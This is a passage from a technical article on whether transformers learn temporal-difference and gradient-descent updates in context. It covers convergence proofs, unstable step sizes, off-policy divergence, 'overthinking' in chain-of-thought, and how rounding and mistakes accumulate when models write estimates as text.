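The shortcut fails on any other process. If the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.9, the true values are about 1.83 and 0.17, but the network still converges to 1.5 and 0.5, however long the trajectory is. If the transition probabilities change from task to task during training, this error raises the training loss, and the network has to use the next states in the prompt.

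All the trajectories in Theorem 3 come from one process, where the shortcut works. On long trajectories from that process, the shortcut also brings the empirical update norm close to zero. The random chains in the experiment are therefore important evidence that the network learned a general procedure.

Fixed features might allow other shortcuts. For example, a network could learn a separate step size for each feature, which would speed up convergence on those features but not on others.

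### A set that training does not leave

Wang and colleagues also looked for a theoretical reason why training might end at TD. They studied a single layer and replaced each random training step with its average. Their theorem is about a set of parameters with only three free numbers, η, c and c′. With these parameters, the network's estimate for a query state with features x_q is

−(η/n) Σ R_{j+1} (c x_j + c′γ x_{j+1})·x_q, summed over j = 0, …, n − 1

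They proved that once the parameters are in this set, the average training step keeps them there. The theorem assumes that the features are independent of the process, and that reordering them or flipping their signs does not change their distribution. No feature then differs from another on average, so the average update treats them all the same.

If c′ is zero and ηc is negative, the formula is the first TD update from zero weights. If c′ is not zero, the network also credits each reward to the state that came after it, which TD does not do. The set therefore also contains procedures other than TD.

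The theorem doesn't show that training enters the set. As Wang, Chandra and Zhang point out, the space of all parameters is an invariant set too, since training can never leave it. A smaller set narrows down where training might end, but we need a separate argument that training enters it.

### Learning from the correct steps

Proofs that training arrives are easier when the network sees the correct result of every step. Huang and colleagues gave their regression network this kind of data. For each problem they computed a sequence of gradient descent estimates w₁, w₂ and so on, with a fixed learning rate η. The network received the sequence up to w_i and had to produce w_{i+1}. If f(w_i) is its output, the loss for one problem is

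½ Σ ‖f(w_i) − w_{i+1}‖², summed over i = 0, …, k

The last target, w_{k+1}, is the true weight vector w\*.

This training gives the network much more information than value errors do. It rules out any procedure whose intermediate estimates differ from those of gradient descent, and it sets the step size, because the network has to match the learning rate in the data. It also trains each step separately, since the network receives the correct w₃ at step 4 even if it made an error at step 3. In the TD experiment, the network has to work with its own estimates from the start.

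For this loss, Huang and colleagues proved that training arrives. They assumed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the exact average loss over all problems. With somewhat more examples than features and a chain of about log d steps, the loss falls below ε after a training time of order

log d + log(1/ε)

for any ε that is not too small, where d is the number of features.

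The starting point already provides most of the structure, though. In the two matrices, every block that the construction doesn't need starts at zero. The two remaining d × d blocks are symmetric, share the same eigenvectors and already have the correct signs. One more entry, which multiplies the outputs yᵢ in the prompt, stays at its correct value of −1 throughout training. The network still has to learn the right sizes.

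This starting point keeps the proof manageable because the unneeded blocks remain at zero throughout training, and the other two blocks change almost independently along each of their shared eigenvectors. In the first stage of training, every direction comes close to its target, but the small errors in the d directions can still add up to a large one. A second stage removes these errors. To analyze it, Huang and colleagues needed finer estimates of how the directions affect one another.

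A low training loss doesn't guarantee good results when the network runs on its own, because each estimate it generates becomes the input for the next step, and errors could grow along the way. Huang and colleagues proved that the errors don't grow this way, because the contributions from all the steps form a convergent series. This also holds for inputs with a different covariance from the training data, within limits set by the learning rate.

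The experiment used random starting values instead of the special start. It had 10 features, 20 examples, a learning rate of 0.4 and 22-by-22 matrices. After 750 training steps with 1,000 problems each, the matrices had the construction's pattern, up to a harmless scaling factor, and all other entries were close to zero.

With at least ten generated steps, the final loss was close to zero, and it continued to fall as the number of steps rose to 40. So the proof requires the special start, but training reached a low loss without it, at least at this size.

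### Arriving from nearby

Liang and Lai also used correct updates as targets, but for methods that improve a policy. In their SARSA experiments, the prompt contains a trajectory and the current weights, and the network has to output the weights after one SARSA update. The loss is half the squared distance between its output and the correct weights.

The best parameters form a curve, because scaling one matrix up and the other down to compensate leaves the output unchanged. Liang and Lai proved that gradient flow converges exponentially fast to a point on this curve if it starts close enough. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning.

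The theorem also specifies how varied the training tasks must be. Features, rewards and weights must be bounded. The weights in the prompt and certain averages over the trajectories must vary in every direction, so that an error in any relevant parameter affects the output. Errors in the two matrices must not cancel out. In the shortcut for the two-state process, by contrast, the network can ignore the next state because the expected next features never change.

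How close the start has to be depends on constants from these conditions, and a random start usually won't be close enough. In the experiments, Liang and Lai set the unneeded blocks to zero and filled the others with small random numbers. Training on 5,000 random decision processes, each with nine states and four actions, still produced the constructed pattern. On 100 new processes, the network's updates improved the policy almost exactly as fast as real SARSA updates.

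In further experiments, the results depended on the attention heads and the prompt. A network with two heads matched the correct updates when it used ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero. A network with one head did not match them with either ReLU or softmax attention. For actor-critic, the prompt normally includes a precomputed quantity that shows how each action's probability depends on the policy's parameters. When Liang and Lai supplied the raw policy features instead, the network no longer learned the exact update to the policy.

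Both convergence proofs therefore depend on training targets that give the update explicitly. For training on value errors alone, the papers by Xie, Wang and their colleagues prove that TD minimises a loss or lies in an invariant set, but their evidence that training reaches TD is experimental.

### Discrete steps and rewards for the answer

Small networks can also learn to run a loop with tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Iteration Head* (2024), Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on tasks such as parity, where the network reads a string of bits and writes after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The trained networks contained an attention head, which they called an iteration head, that finds the input token needed for the current step. The network then combines that token with its latest written result. The iteration head reads one new input at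 each step, whereas the TD layer goes through the whole trajectory every time.

These networks also learned from correct intermediate results. Developers of reasoning models often reward only the final answer instead, so the model must find the steps itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single layer of linear attention can learn a step-by-step procedure from such rewards if the training data include enough easy problems.

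In the task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, and names a starting point. The network has to name the last point of the chain containing the starting point. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and receives a reward of 1 if this is the right end and 0 otherwise. Following the links forward solves the problem, but a much longer random walk that stays on the right chain and mostly steps backward also solves it and earns the same reward.

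The proof assumes that the network initially prefers forward steps slightly over backward ones, as it might after earlier training, and that it sometimes jumps between chains. It also keeps the value matrix constant and trains only the attention scores. Suppose a fraction c of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, and the rest start far away. Then after a training time of order

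n² / (cε²)

every step is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, even on problems of lengths that never occurred in training.

Training fails without easy problems. If every problem requires a number of steps that is at least a fixed fraction of n, the network's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. On a long walk, an untrained network almost certainly makes a jump at some point, and is then equally likely to finish at either end. A slightly stronger preference for forward steps therefore barely changes the reward, so the network gets almost no training signal. Near the end of a chain, the same preference affects the reward much more.

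Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained it on systems of arithmetic equations where finding one variable requires finding others first, and again rewarded only the answer and its format. On problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after training on that difficulty alone and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. A mixture from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though none of its problems were as hard as the test problems. Training on only very easy problems also failed.

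Policy evaluation has easy problems too, since tasks with a low discount factor need only a few updates. Xie and colleagues trained only with a discount factor of 0.9. A useful follow-up would repeat their experiment with 0.99, where the estimates are usually still far from the fixed point after 16 generated tokens, and test whether adding tasks with lower discount factors helps the network learn TD.

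## When do further steps stop helping or do harm?

With a suitable step size, the generated estimates settle at values determined by the context, but they may come closer to the true values before they settle. Suppose the agent in the two-state example goes through A, A, A, B, A. After six tokens, batch TD with α = 1 gives (1.56, 0.51), very close to the true values of 1.5 and 0.5. The estimates then keep rising and settle at (1.71, 0.86), because A is more common in this trajectory than in the long run. Stopping after six tokens would have given more accurate estimates, but this can't be determined from the prompt.

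Here the estimates at least converge. In other cases they grow without limit, and every further token makes them worse.

### A step size that does not fit the task

The step size α is fixed in the network's parameters, so it may not suit a new task. In the two-state example, α = 1 works well. Suppose we triple the features, so that x(A) is (3, 0) and x(B) is (0, 3). The process and its values stay the same, and weights a third as large would represent those values. But each entry of the matrix A is a product of two features, so the entries become nine times as large, and the eigenvalues rise from 0.25 and 0.5 to 2.25 and 4.5.

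Each update multiplies the error component for eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ. These factors are 0.75 and 0.5 with the original features, and −1.25 and −3.5 with the tripled features. A negative factor means the update overshoots the fixed point, and a magnitude above 1 means it lands farther away than it started.

| Tokens | Values of A and B, original features | Values of A and B, tripled features |
|---|---|---|
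| 1 | (0.50, 0.00) | (4.50, 0.00) |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.06) | (−6.19, 5.06) |
| 3 | (1.02, 0.14) | (24.89, −18.98) |
| 4 | (1.15, 0.21) | (−75.97, 73.09) |

When the eigenvalues λ are real, the estimates converge only if every αλ lies between 0 and 2. With the tripled features, α has to be below about 0.44. The theorem by Xie and colleagues allows step sizes only up to μ/L, which falls from 1 to 1/9. A longer trajectory would not help, since the eigenvalues would stay about the same. Dividing the features by 3 before writing the prompt would solve the problem, but someone has to know to do this.

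Huang and colleagues' guarantee for regression inputs with a new covariance matrix has a similar condition. All eigenvalues of that matrix must lie between δ/η and (2 − δ)/η, where η is the learning rate in the training data and δ is a small positive constant. The upper limit rules out overshooting, and the lower limit rules out directions in which the error hardly shrinks. Their experiment used η = 0.4 and inputs whose covariance eigenvalues were all 1. Multiplying those inputs by 3 would raise the eigenvalues to 9. Each step would then multiply the error by about −2.6, even with plenty of examples.

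### Data from a different policy

TD can also diverge at every step size if the trajectory comes from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The usual example relies on states sharing a feature. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a single feature equals 1 for state A and 2 for state B, so their value estimates are w and 2w. The policy being evaluated moves to A or B with equal probability, but the data come from another policy that spent 90% of its time in A. Reweighting the transitions can correct the next-state probabilities, but 90% of the weight still falls on transitions that start in A.

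The next state's feature is 1.5 on average, so its discounted estimate is 1.35w. A transition out of A therefore gives an average correction of

1 + 1.35w − w = 1 + 0.35w

and a transition out of B gives

2 × (1.35w − 2w) = −1.3w

Weighting these 90% and 10% gives a correction of 0.9 + 0.185w, which grows with w. With α = 1, w reaches about 140 after 20 updates. The estimate for B is then 280, although its true value is 4.5. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

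Raising w to correct the estimate for A raises the estimate for B by twice as much, and B's estimate is part of A's target. Transitions that start at B normally counteract this. If half the transitions started at B, the average correction would be 0.5 − 0.475w, and w would settle at about 1.05. The estimates diverge once more than 79% of the transitions start at A.

Leemon Baird published a more striking example in 1995. All its rewards are zero and the features can express the true values exactly, but the weights still grow without limit. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy also found cases of divergence, but they proved that linear TD converges on data from the policy being evaluated. Xie and colleagues rely on the same setting, and their error bounds for generated tokens require a positive μ, which data from another policy cannot guarantee. If every state has its own feature and the step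 size is small enough, the weights do not diverge even on such data, because each update is still a contraction.

Methods that improve a policy often have to learn from such data. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, built a two-layer transformer that carries out one update of a smoothed form of Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of acting as well as possible and can use data from any policy that tries enough actions in enough states. The first layer uses softmax attention to weight the possible next actions by their estimated values, and the second uses linear attention to compute the correction. After training, the network performed about as well as Q-learning on new tasks. The paper's convergence theorem covers training but does not guarantee that repeated updates settle, and if they diverge, a network that reproduces the update exactly will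 diverge too.

Liang and Lai avoided this mismatch when they ran their trained network repeatedly, because they used the new policy to collect the next stretch of trajectory after every update. A chain of thought about a fixed prompt doesn't get new data this way.

### An update learned from too few tasks

So far the update was correct, but a trained network may have learned a slightly wrong one, and repeating it can enlarge a small error. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, calculated when this happens in linear regression.

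Their prompt is nearly the same as the one Huang and colleagues used. During training, the network sees a limited number of regression tasks and has to output the hidden weights w\* in a single step. Its only trainable part is a square matrix, called H here, which takes the place of the learning rate. At test time the network generates one estimate after another for a new task of the same kind:

w_{t+1} = w_t − H Ĉ (w_t − w\*)

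Ĉ is the average of x xᵀ over the examples in the prompt. The error e_t = w_t − w\* is therefore the starting error multiplied t times by the same matrix:

e_t = (I − HĈ)^t e_0

H comes from training and Ĉ from the prompt. When the numbers of dimensions, examples and training tasks are all large, the average error depends on t, the amount of noise in the training data and two ratios. One is the number of examples per dimension in each prompt, and the other is the number of training tasks per dimension. If the squared error starts at 1, it behaves in the long run like

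limit + K t^(−1/2) Λ^t

where K is a constant and Λ is the factor by which the error grows or shrinks at each step. This gives four regimes:

- In exponential decay, there are enough training tasks and more than one example per dimension. Λ is below 1 and the error goes to zero.
- In polynomial decay, the number of training tasks is exactly at a threshold and Λ is 1. The error falls in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many steps.
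- In saturation, there are enough training tasks but less than one example per dimension. The estimates converge, but the error stays above zero.
- In overthinking, there are too few training tasks and Λ is above 1. The error may fall at first, but then it grows exponentially.

With two examples per dimension and no noise, the threshold is 3.5 training tasks per dimension. In 50 dimensions this would mean 100 examples per prompt and 175 training tasks. The long-run change per step, calculated from the formulas of Takanami and Pehlevan, depends on the number of tasks as follows:

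| Training tasks per dimension | Long-run change in squared error per step |
|---|---|
| 2 | grows by 24% |
| 3 | grows by 4% |
| 3.5 | falls only as 1/√t |
| 5 | falls by 5% |
| 10 | falls by 10% |
| Unlimited | falls by 11% |

The margin is small because training optimises a single step. With unlimited tasks and two examples per dimension, H amounts to a learning rate of 2/3 in every direction, which is the best choice for one step. But the examples in a prompt are never spread perfectly evenly, and the largest eigenvalue of Ĉ is about 2.9. Multiplied by 2/3, this gives 1.94, just under the limit of 2. Each step therefore multiplies the error in the corresponding direction by −0.94. Small mistakes in H are enough to push this factor below −1, and the estimates then oscillate with growing size, as with the tripled features.

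Adding examples can make the chain less stable. Without noise, the chain needs more than 6 training tasks per dimension to be stable with half an example per dimension. This threshold rises without limit as the number of examples approaches one per dimension, where the best single step already reaches the limit of 2. It then falls to 3.5 with two examples per dimension and about 1.6 with four. A network trained on ten tasks per dimension would therefore be stable with half an example per dimension but unstable with one. Noise in the training data can lower the threshold because it leads the network to learn smaller steps.

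In the saturation regime, the prompt contains too little information to determine all the weights. With half an example per dimension, there are only half as many equations as unknown weights, so even a perfect update could remove only half of the squared error. With ten training tasks per dimension, the error settles at 0.5625 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.0625 comes from mistakes in H, which change the estimate in directions that the examples give no information about.

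In the overthinking regime, there is a best number of steps. Just below the threshold, this number is inversely proportional to how many more training tasks are needed to reach the threshold, so halving that shortfall doubles the best number of steps. The error at the best number of steps falls only with the square root of that number. For two examples and three training tasks per dimension, the long-run formula gives a best number of roughly 13 steps.

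Takanami and Pehlevan describe their derivation as not fully rigorous, but simulation results approach the formulas' predictions as the number of dimensions grows. They also tested two networks, one with linear attention and one with softmax attention, in which training could change all the query, key and value matrices. The tasks had 50 dimensions and no noise, and training again used a single step. They then had the networks generate 20 steps on 4,096 new tasks.

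The linear and softmax networks showed the same three patterns. With few training tasks, the error fell and then rose again (overthinking). With more tasks, it either levelled off (saturation) or kept falling (decay), depending on the number of examples. So overthinking does not require linear attention or a hand-picked set of trainable parameters, at least in this task. The softmax network improved more slowly than the linear one, possibly because softmax limits the size of each update.

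### Would the same happen with TD?

The theory is about regression, but part of it carries over to TD easily. If training put a general matrix H where the construction by Xie and colleagues has αI, the distance from the prompt's own TD fixed point after k tokens would be

(I − HÂ)^k e_0

Each step would shrink or enlarge the error depending on the eigenvalues of HÂ, which can be complex because Â is not symmetric. The estimates converge from every starting point only if every eigenvalue is less than a distance of 1 from the number 1.

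The thresholds do not carry over to TD. Takanami and Pehlevan could calculate them because their examples are independent and normally distributed, which makes the behaviour of Ĉ well known. In TD, successive transitions in a trajectory depend on each other, and Â also contains the features of the next state. To calculate thresholds for TD, one would have to work out how the eigenvalues of HÂ vary between new trajectories and which H training produces from a limited number of processes.

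The training also differs. Xie and colleagues trained their networks on chains of 16 tokens, so an H that diverged within that length would have caused large errors during training. They also used up to about 1,700 processes per feature, which would be far more than enough if TD needed roughly as many tasks as regression does.

An experiment could settle much of this by training the same network on 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 processes, letting it generate several hundred tokens on new processes, and comparing each estimate with the true values. If the theory applies to these networks, the estimates from those trained on few processes should reach their lowest error early and then diverge.

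### Training data that miss part of the task

A network can also overthink after unlimited training, if the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied this in the same kind of regression problem. They trained a layer of linear attention to output the weights in one step, and proved that gradient descent from a suitable start leads to the update

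w_{k+1} = w_k − Γ⁻¹ Ĉ (w_k − w\*)

If the training prompts are long, Γ is close to the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The network then takes larger steps in directions where the training inputs varied little. This helps on similar test data, because all parts of the error shrink at about the same rate, as in Newton's method.

The same adjustment does harm when the variance in some direction is much larger in the test than in training. If it is r times as large, each step multiplies the error in that direction by about 1 − r, so the error grows when r is above 2.

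In one experiment, the variances of the training inputs in ten directions were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The test inputs had the same total variance, spread evenly. The ratio of test variance to training variance was 2.9 in the weakest training direction and exceeded the limit of 2 in four of the ten directions. As the theory predicts, longer chains increased the test error, and longer prompts increased it further. One reason may be that short training prompts add a term to Γ that keeps the steps small.

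Javanmard and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters. They trained it to generate intermediate estimates, but its error still rose with chain length when the training data covered some directions poorly. Training on more than one step therefore does not reliably prevent this increase.

One remedy for overthinking is to choose the training tasks well. The analysis defines a task's difficulty as its total variance divided by the variance in its weakest direction. Difficult tasks need longer chains because the error in the weakest direction shrinks most slowly. According to the analysis, training tasks should be varied, similar to the target task and difficult enough to include the target's weak directions. In simulations, choosing tasks this way prevented overthinking.

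They also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy received reinforcement learning on problems about greatest common divisors, and another on polynomial roots. Both copies and the original model then solved new problems about greatest common divisors:

| Model | Accuracy, chains under 1,000 characters | Accuracy, chains of 1,000 to 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4% | 27.2% |
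| Trained on divisors | 75.0% | 38.4% |
| Trained on polynomials | 29.0% | 20.8% |

Javanmard and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning does harm when the training data do not cover the task. On the longer chains, the model trained on polynomials fell 6.4 percentage points behind the original, compared with 1.4 points on the shorter ones. But the models generated chains of varying length, and they write more when a problem is hard, so the two columns cover different problems. Even the model with the right training did much worse on the longer chains, where extra steps should help it according to the theory. Measuring the effect of length requires lengthening the reasoning on the same problems.

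### Overthinking in reasoning models

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended the reasoning of three open models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. All three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on the larger model's outputs. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, the researchers blocked the end marker, inserted the word "Wait" and let the model continue. Earlier work had found that this raises accuracy.

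The three problem sets contained 1,320 grade-school problems, 500 harder ones and 30 from a mathematics competition. For every model on every problem set, accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. In one case, it rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the reasoning at exact lengths between 256 and 16,384 tokens and again found that accuracy declined with longer reasoning.

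This is better evidence than a comparison of short and long answers, because the problems stay the same. But the models are small and date from early 2025, so we can't infer much from the numbers about whether accuracy peaks in current models, or where.

The curve has the shape that Takanami and Pehlevan's theory predicts for a network with too little training, but other mechanisms produce the same shape. Ghosal and colleagues propose one in which a model's answer is a random draw from a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the correct answer. If the two centres are far apart and the model's curve is narrow, its answers almost always miss. Widening the model's curve produces more hits at first, but further widening spreads the answers too thinly. The expected reward is highest when the two variances add up to the squared distance between the centres. In this account,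 the model's typical answer never improves, even while accuracy is rising.

To test the idea, the researchers repeatedly sampled answers from the smallest model after each inserted "Wait". The answers varied more as the reasoning grew longer, and the variety rose steeply where accuracy fell. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit an unstable update. If every step enlarges errors, it also enlarges small differences between two chains, so their answers diverge.

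Ghosal and colleagues also divided the same number of tokens among several independent chains and took the most common answer. Accuracy was up to 20% higher than with one long chain. Both randomness and a faulty update could explain this gain. Voting removes random mistakes but not a mistake that all the chains share, and the separate chains were also shorter, which would limit the harm from a faulty update. Voting among chains that are all as long as the single one would separate the effect of voting from the effect of length.

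The experiment itself may also cause some of the decline. In the theory, the network repeats the same update under the same conditions. In the experiment, the researchers inserted "Wait" each time the model was about to stop, so its text came to contain many insertions that it would not have generated itself. A model might also treat "Wait" as a sign that its answer is wrong and change a correct one.

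For these reasons, the theory's predictions resemble the measurements, but the theory does not yet explain them. It also predicts more than a rise and then a fall in accuracy. Models trained on more varied tasks should reach peak accuracy after more steps, even if they are equally accurate on short chains. On problems with numerical answers, the intermediate answers should alternate between too high and too low by growing amounts, which random drift would not produce. Researchers could check for this alternation by asking a model for its current answer after each stage of its reasoning.

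## What happens when the estimates must be written as text?

In the proofs, every token passes an exact vector to the next step. A language model that reasons in words rather than hidden states has to write each estimate in digits. It rounds the estimates, and sometimes it miscalculates or miscopies a digit. How much these errors matter depends on how later updates change them.

### How far errors can add up

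Suppose an exact update brings any two estimates closer together by at least a factor r, which is below 1, and writing down the result adds an error of at most e. Let D_k be the largest difference, over all states, between the written estimates and those an exact calculation would have reached after k steps. The next update shrinks the old difference, and writing adds a new error:

D_{k+1} ≤ r D_k + e

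Both calculations start from the same estimates, so D₀ = 0. Applying the inequality k times gives

D_k ≤ e (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) < e / (1 − r)

The accumulated error therefore stays below e/(1 − r), however long the chain is. In the two-state example with γ = 0.5 and α = 1, r is 0.75, so the total is at most four times the largest single error. A single mistake also shrinks, and less than 6% of it remains after ten correct updates. Theorem 2 of Xie and colleagues has the same structure, except that its added error comes from the limited data in the prompt.

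With a discount factor of 0.99, r rises to 0.995 and the limit becomes 200 times the largest single error.

In other procedures, the effect of a mistake doesn't shrink over time. If a model is tracking the order of five cups while someone swaps them two at a time, one wrong swap makes every later order wrong unless another mistake undoes it. Applying the same swap to two different orders never makes them the same, so r is effectively 1 and the bound no longer applies. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, the chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. In the two-state example, by contrast, a TD chain in which one update in a hundred is off by 1 has an average accumulated error of at most 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, even after 500 steps.

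A running total lies between these cases. An error of 10 in the total stays at 10, and further errors add to it. If the errors all have the same sign, the accumulated error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) found such error growth in a model of a trained network. The network learns regression from short sequences of correct gradient descent steps. If the prompts have more examples than dimensions but there are too few training sequences, it learns to correct its estimate in only some directions. In the others, it adds the same term from the data at every step without subtracting what the estimate already explains. The error then grows linearly with the number of steps, and the squared error quadratically. If the learned update instead enlarges existing errors, they grow exponentially.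 With more examples than dimensions, the network learns the exact update once the number of training tasks times the number of steps after the first in each sequence exceeds the number of dimensions. In 50 dimensions with three-step sequences, this takes more than 25 tasks.

The bound e/(1 − r) applies to a chain that actually carries out TD updates, but not necessarily to written reasoning in general. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that analyses reasoning errors in similar terms, concludes that methods such as self-correction can reduce particular failures, but that published results don't establish that reasoning is contractive overall.

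### Rounding in the two-state example

The table shows what happens if a model calculates every update correctly but writes the weights with one decimal, rounding halves upward.

| Token | Exact weights | Weights rounded at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.000) | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0.813, 0.063) | (0.8, 0.1) |
| 3 | (1.016, 0.141) | (1.0, 0.2) |
| 4 | (1.152, 0.215) | (1.2, 0.3) |
| 5 | (1.247, 0.278) | (1.3, 0.3) |
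| 6 | (1.314, 0.330) | (1.4, 0.4) |
| 7 | (1.363, 0.370) | (1.4, 0.4) |

The exact weights converge to (1.5, 0.5), but the rounded ones stop at (1.4, 0.4). From there, a correct update gives (1.425, 0.425), which rounds back to (1.4, 0.4). Corrections shrink as the estimates approach the fixed point, and rounding removes any correction smaller than half a unit in the last written digit, so the chain appears to have converged before it reaches the fixed point.

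Rounding to one decimal adds an error of at most 0.05, so the bound on the distance from the fixed point is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Here the distance is 0.1. If the rounded estimates start from (2, 1) instead, they stop at (1.7, 0.7), exactly 0.2 away.

When written to two decimals, the estimates stop changing at (1.49, 0.49) after 14 tokens. But if the discount factor is 0.99 and they are written to one decimal, they stop at (40.6, 39.6), although the true values are 50.5 and 49.5. Three decimals would keep the error within 0.1.

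Writing a few more digits therefore solves the rounding problem, but each update then takes more tokens. Discrete tokens are sufficient in principle. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer writing a chain of thought can simulate ordinary algorithms on numbers of limited length, and that the number of extra steps grows only with a power of the logarithm of the input size.

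Systematic mistakes are more serious because they change the fixed point. If a model always multiplies by 0.6 where the discount factor is 0.5, its estimates converge smoothly to (1.75, 0.75). If it always cuts off the second decimal instead of rounding, they stop at (1.2, 0.2). More steps don't correct either error, or the error that results when the model copies a reward wrongly at the beginning and uses the wrong number in every update.

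Random errors accumulate less than constant ones because they partly cancel. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the accumulated error is at most about σ/√(1 − r²), which is 1.5σ for r = 0.75 and 10σ for r = 0.995. A constant error can grow to 4 times its size for r = 0.75 and 200 times for r = 0.995.

### Sampling the next estimate

A language model usually draws its tokens at random, so its errors can differ from run to run. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing*, model this by adding randomness to the regression network that Huang and colleagues designed. They assume suitable parameters rather than training the network.

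In one setting, the sampling step adds normally distributed noise to the weights after every gradient descent update, and the final estimates of many chains are then averaged. If the noise has the same distribution at every step, this average does no better than one chain without noise. The update is linear and the noise has mean zero, so the average follows the noiseless path. The same argument holds for TD.

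They also study noise that grows with the size of the estimate. Averaging such chains can do better than plain gradient descent when the outputs in the prompt contain errors, because a long noiseless chain starts to fit those errors. But the number of chains has to grow faster than the number of features.

The second setting is closer to writing with a fixed vocabulary. Each hidden weight is either zero or one, and the number of ones, k, is known. After each update, the sampling step sets negative weights to zero, scales the rest into probabilities and draws k positions for the ones, so every token holds one of a limited number of vectors. Chen and colleagues compare a majority vote over many such chains with greedy decoding, which always puts the ones at the k largest weights.

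With enough examples, greedy decoding and a majority vote over long chains of thought both find the true weights. With one example and ten weights, only one of which is 1, greedy decoding succeeds only about 20% of the time because it often cycles through wrong vectors. The majority vote still reaches high accuracy.

The rounded TD chain gets stuck for a similar reason, since the same estimate always leads to the same next estimate. Random rounding would prevent this. If a model wrote 1.425 as 1.4 three times out of four and as 1.5 otherwise, the written value would be right on average, and the estimates would drift towards 1.5 and then fluctuate around it. This works only if the model rounds with the right probabilities, which random sampling does not guarantee. The theory also treats each estimate as a single draw, while a language model writes a number digit by digit, and a mistake in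 the first digit causes a much larger error than one in the last.

### Following a long procedure

Whether a language model can carry out TD in text depends first on how reliably it follows any long procedure. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this by supplying both the plan and the knowledge needed for the task. Each prompt contained a dictionary of words and their whole-number values. The model had to look up the numbers for a list of words and keep a running total.

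Models that answered directly, including the large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, couldn't handle more than about six words at once. With written reasoning, the longest list on which a model was right at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now more than a year old.

If every step is correct with the same probability p, and no mistake is ever corrected, the number of steps a model completes with probability s is

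ln(s) / ln(p)

By this formula, GPT-5 made roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. One TD update in the two-state example takes about 18 arithmetic operations, so the 17 updates needed for a hundredfold reduction in error would take about 300 operations, and the 919 needed with a discount factor of 0.99 would take about 16,500. The comparison is rough because multiplying decimals is harder than adding whole numbers, and because a TD chain can recover from some of its mistakes.

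The formula also assumes that p stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues found that it didn't. They replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made new ones. They call this self-conditioning, and it also affected larger models.

Self-conditioning could undermine the bound on accumulated error. Suppose the error added at each step is at most e + cD_k, so that it grows with the error already present. The limit then becomes

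e / (1 − r − c)

provided that r + c is below 1. With r = 0.75, the chain can tolerate any c below 0.25, but with r = 0.995 it needs c below 0.005. Sinha and colleagues measured how often models made mistakes and not how large the mistakes were, so their results don't provide a value for c.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when all the earlier answers were wrong, but the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the prompt. In a chain of TD estimates, each update must start from the previous estimate, so a model can't avoid its earlier mistakes this way.

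*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) distinguished mistakes made in a single step from mistakes carried over from earlier steps. Models had to follow the rules of a finite-state machine, and the researchers scored each new state against both the model's own previous state and the true path. A model could apply a rule correctly and still reach the wrong state if an earlier step was wrong. Performance collapsed when models had to make two moves at once without written reasoning, and largely recovered when they wrote down the intermediate state.

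More recent results are mixed. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, each combining two earlier values. Average accuracy fell from 63% for the shortest procedures to 20% for the longest. For the ten models that usually showed their steps, the researchers checked each value against the model's own previous values. The share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% to 28%.

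The types of mistake matter more for TD than the overall score. Some were small approximations, of the kind that later TD updates would shrink. For one model, Magistral Small, the share of steps before the first mistake rose from 52% to 85% when the researchers allowed an error of 1% per step instead of 0.1%. But models also used the wrong earlier value or skipped steps, and these mistakes made up 23% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36% in the longest. Many runs also ended without an answer, and the contraction in TD doesn't help when a model stops carrying out the updates.

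*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, November 2026) describes a stricter test, in which GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated 116 randomly generated Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, so one wrong symbol can change everything that follows. The prompt broke each transition into seven simple text operations. A program checked the tape after every transition and ended the run at the first mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 transitions onward.

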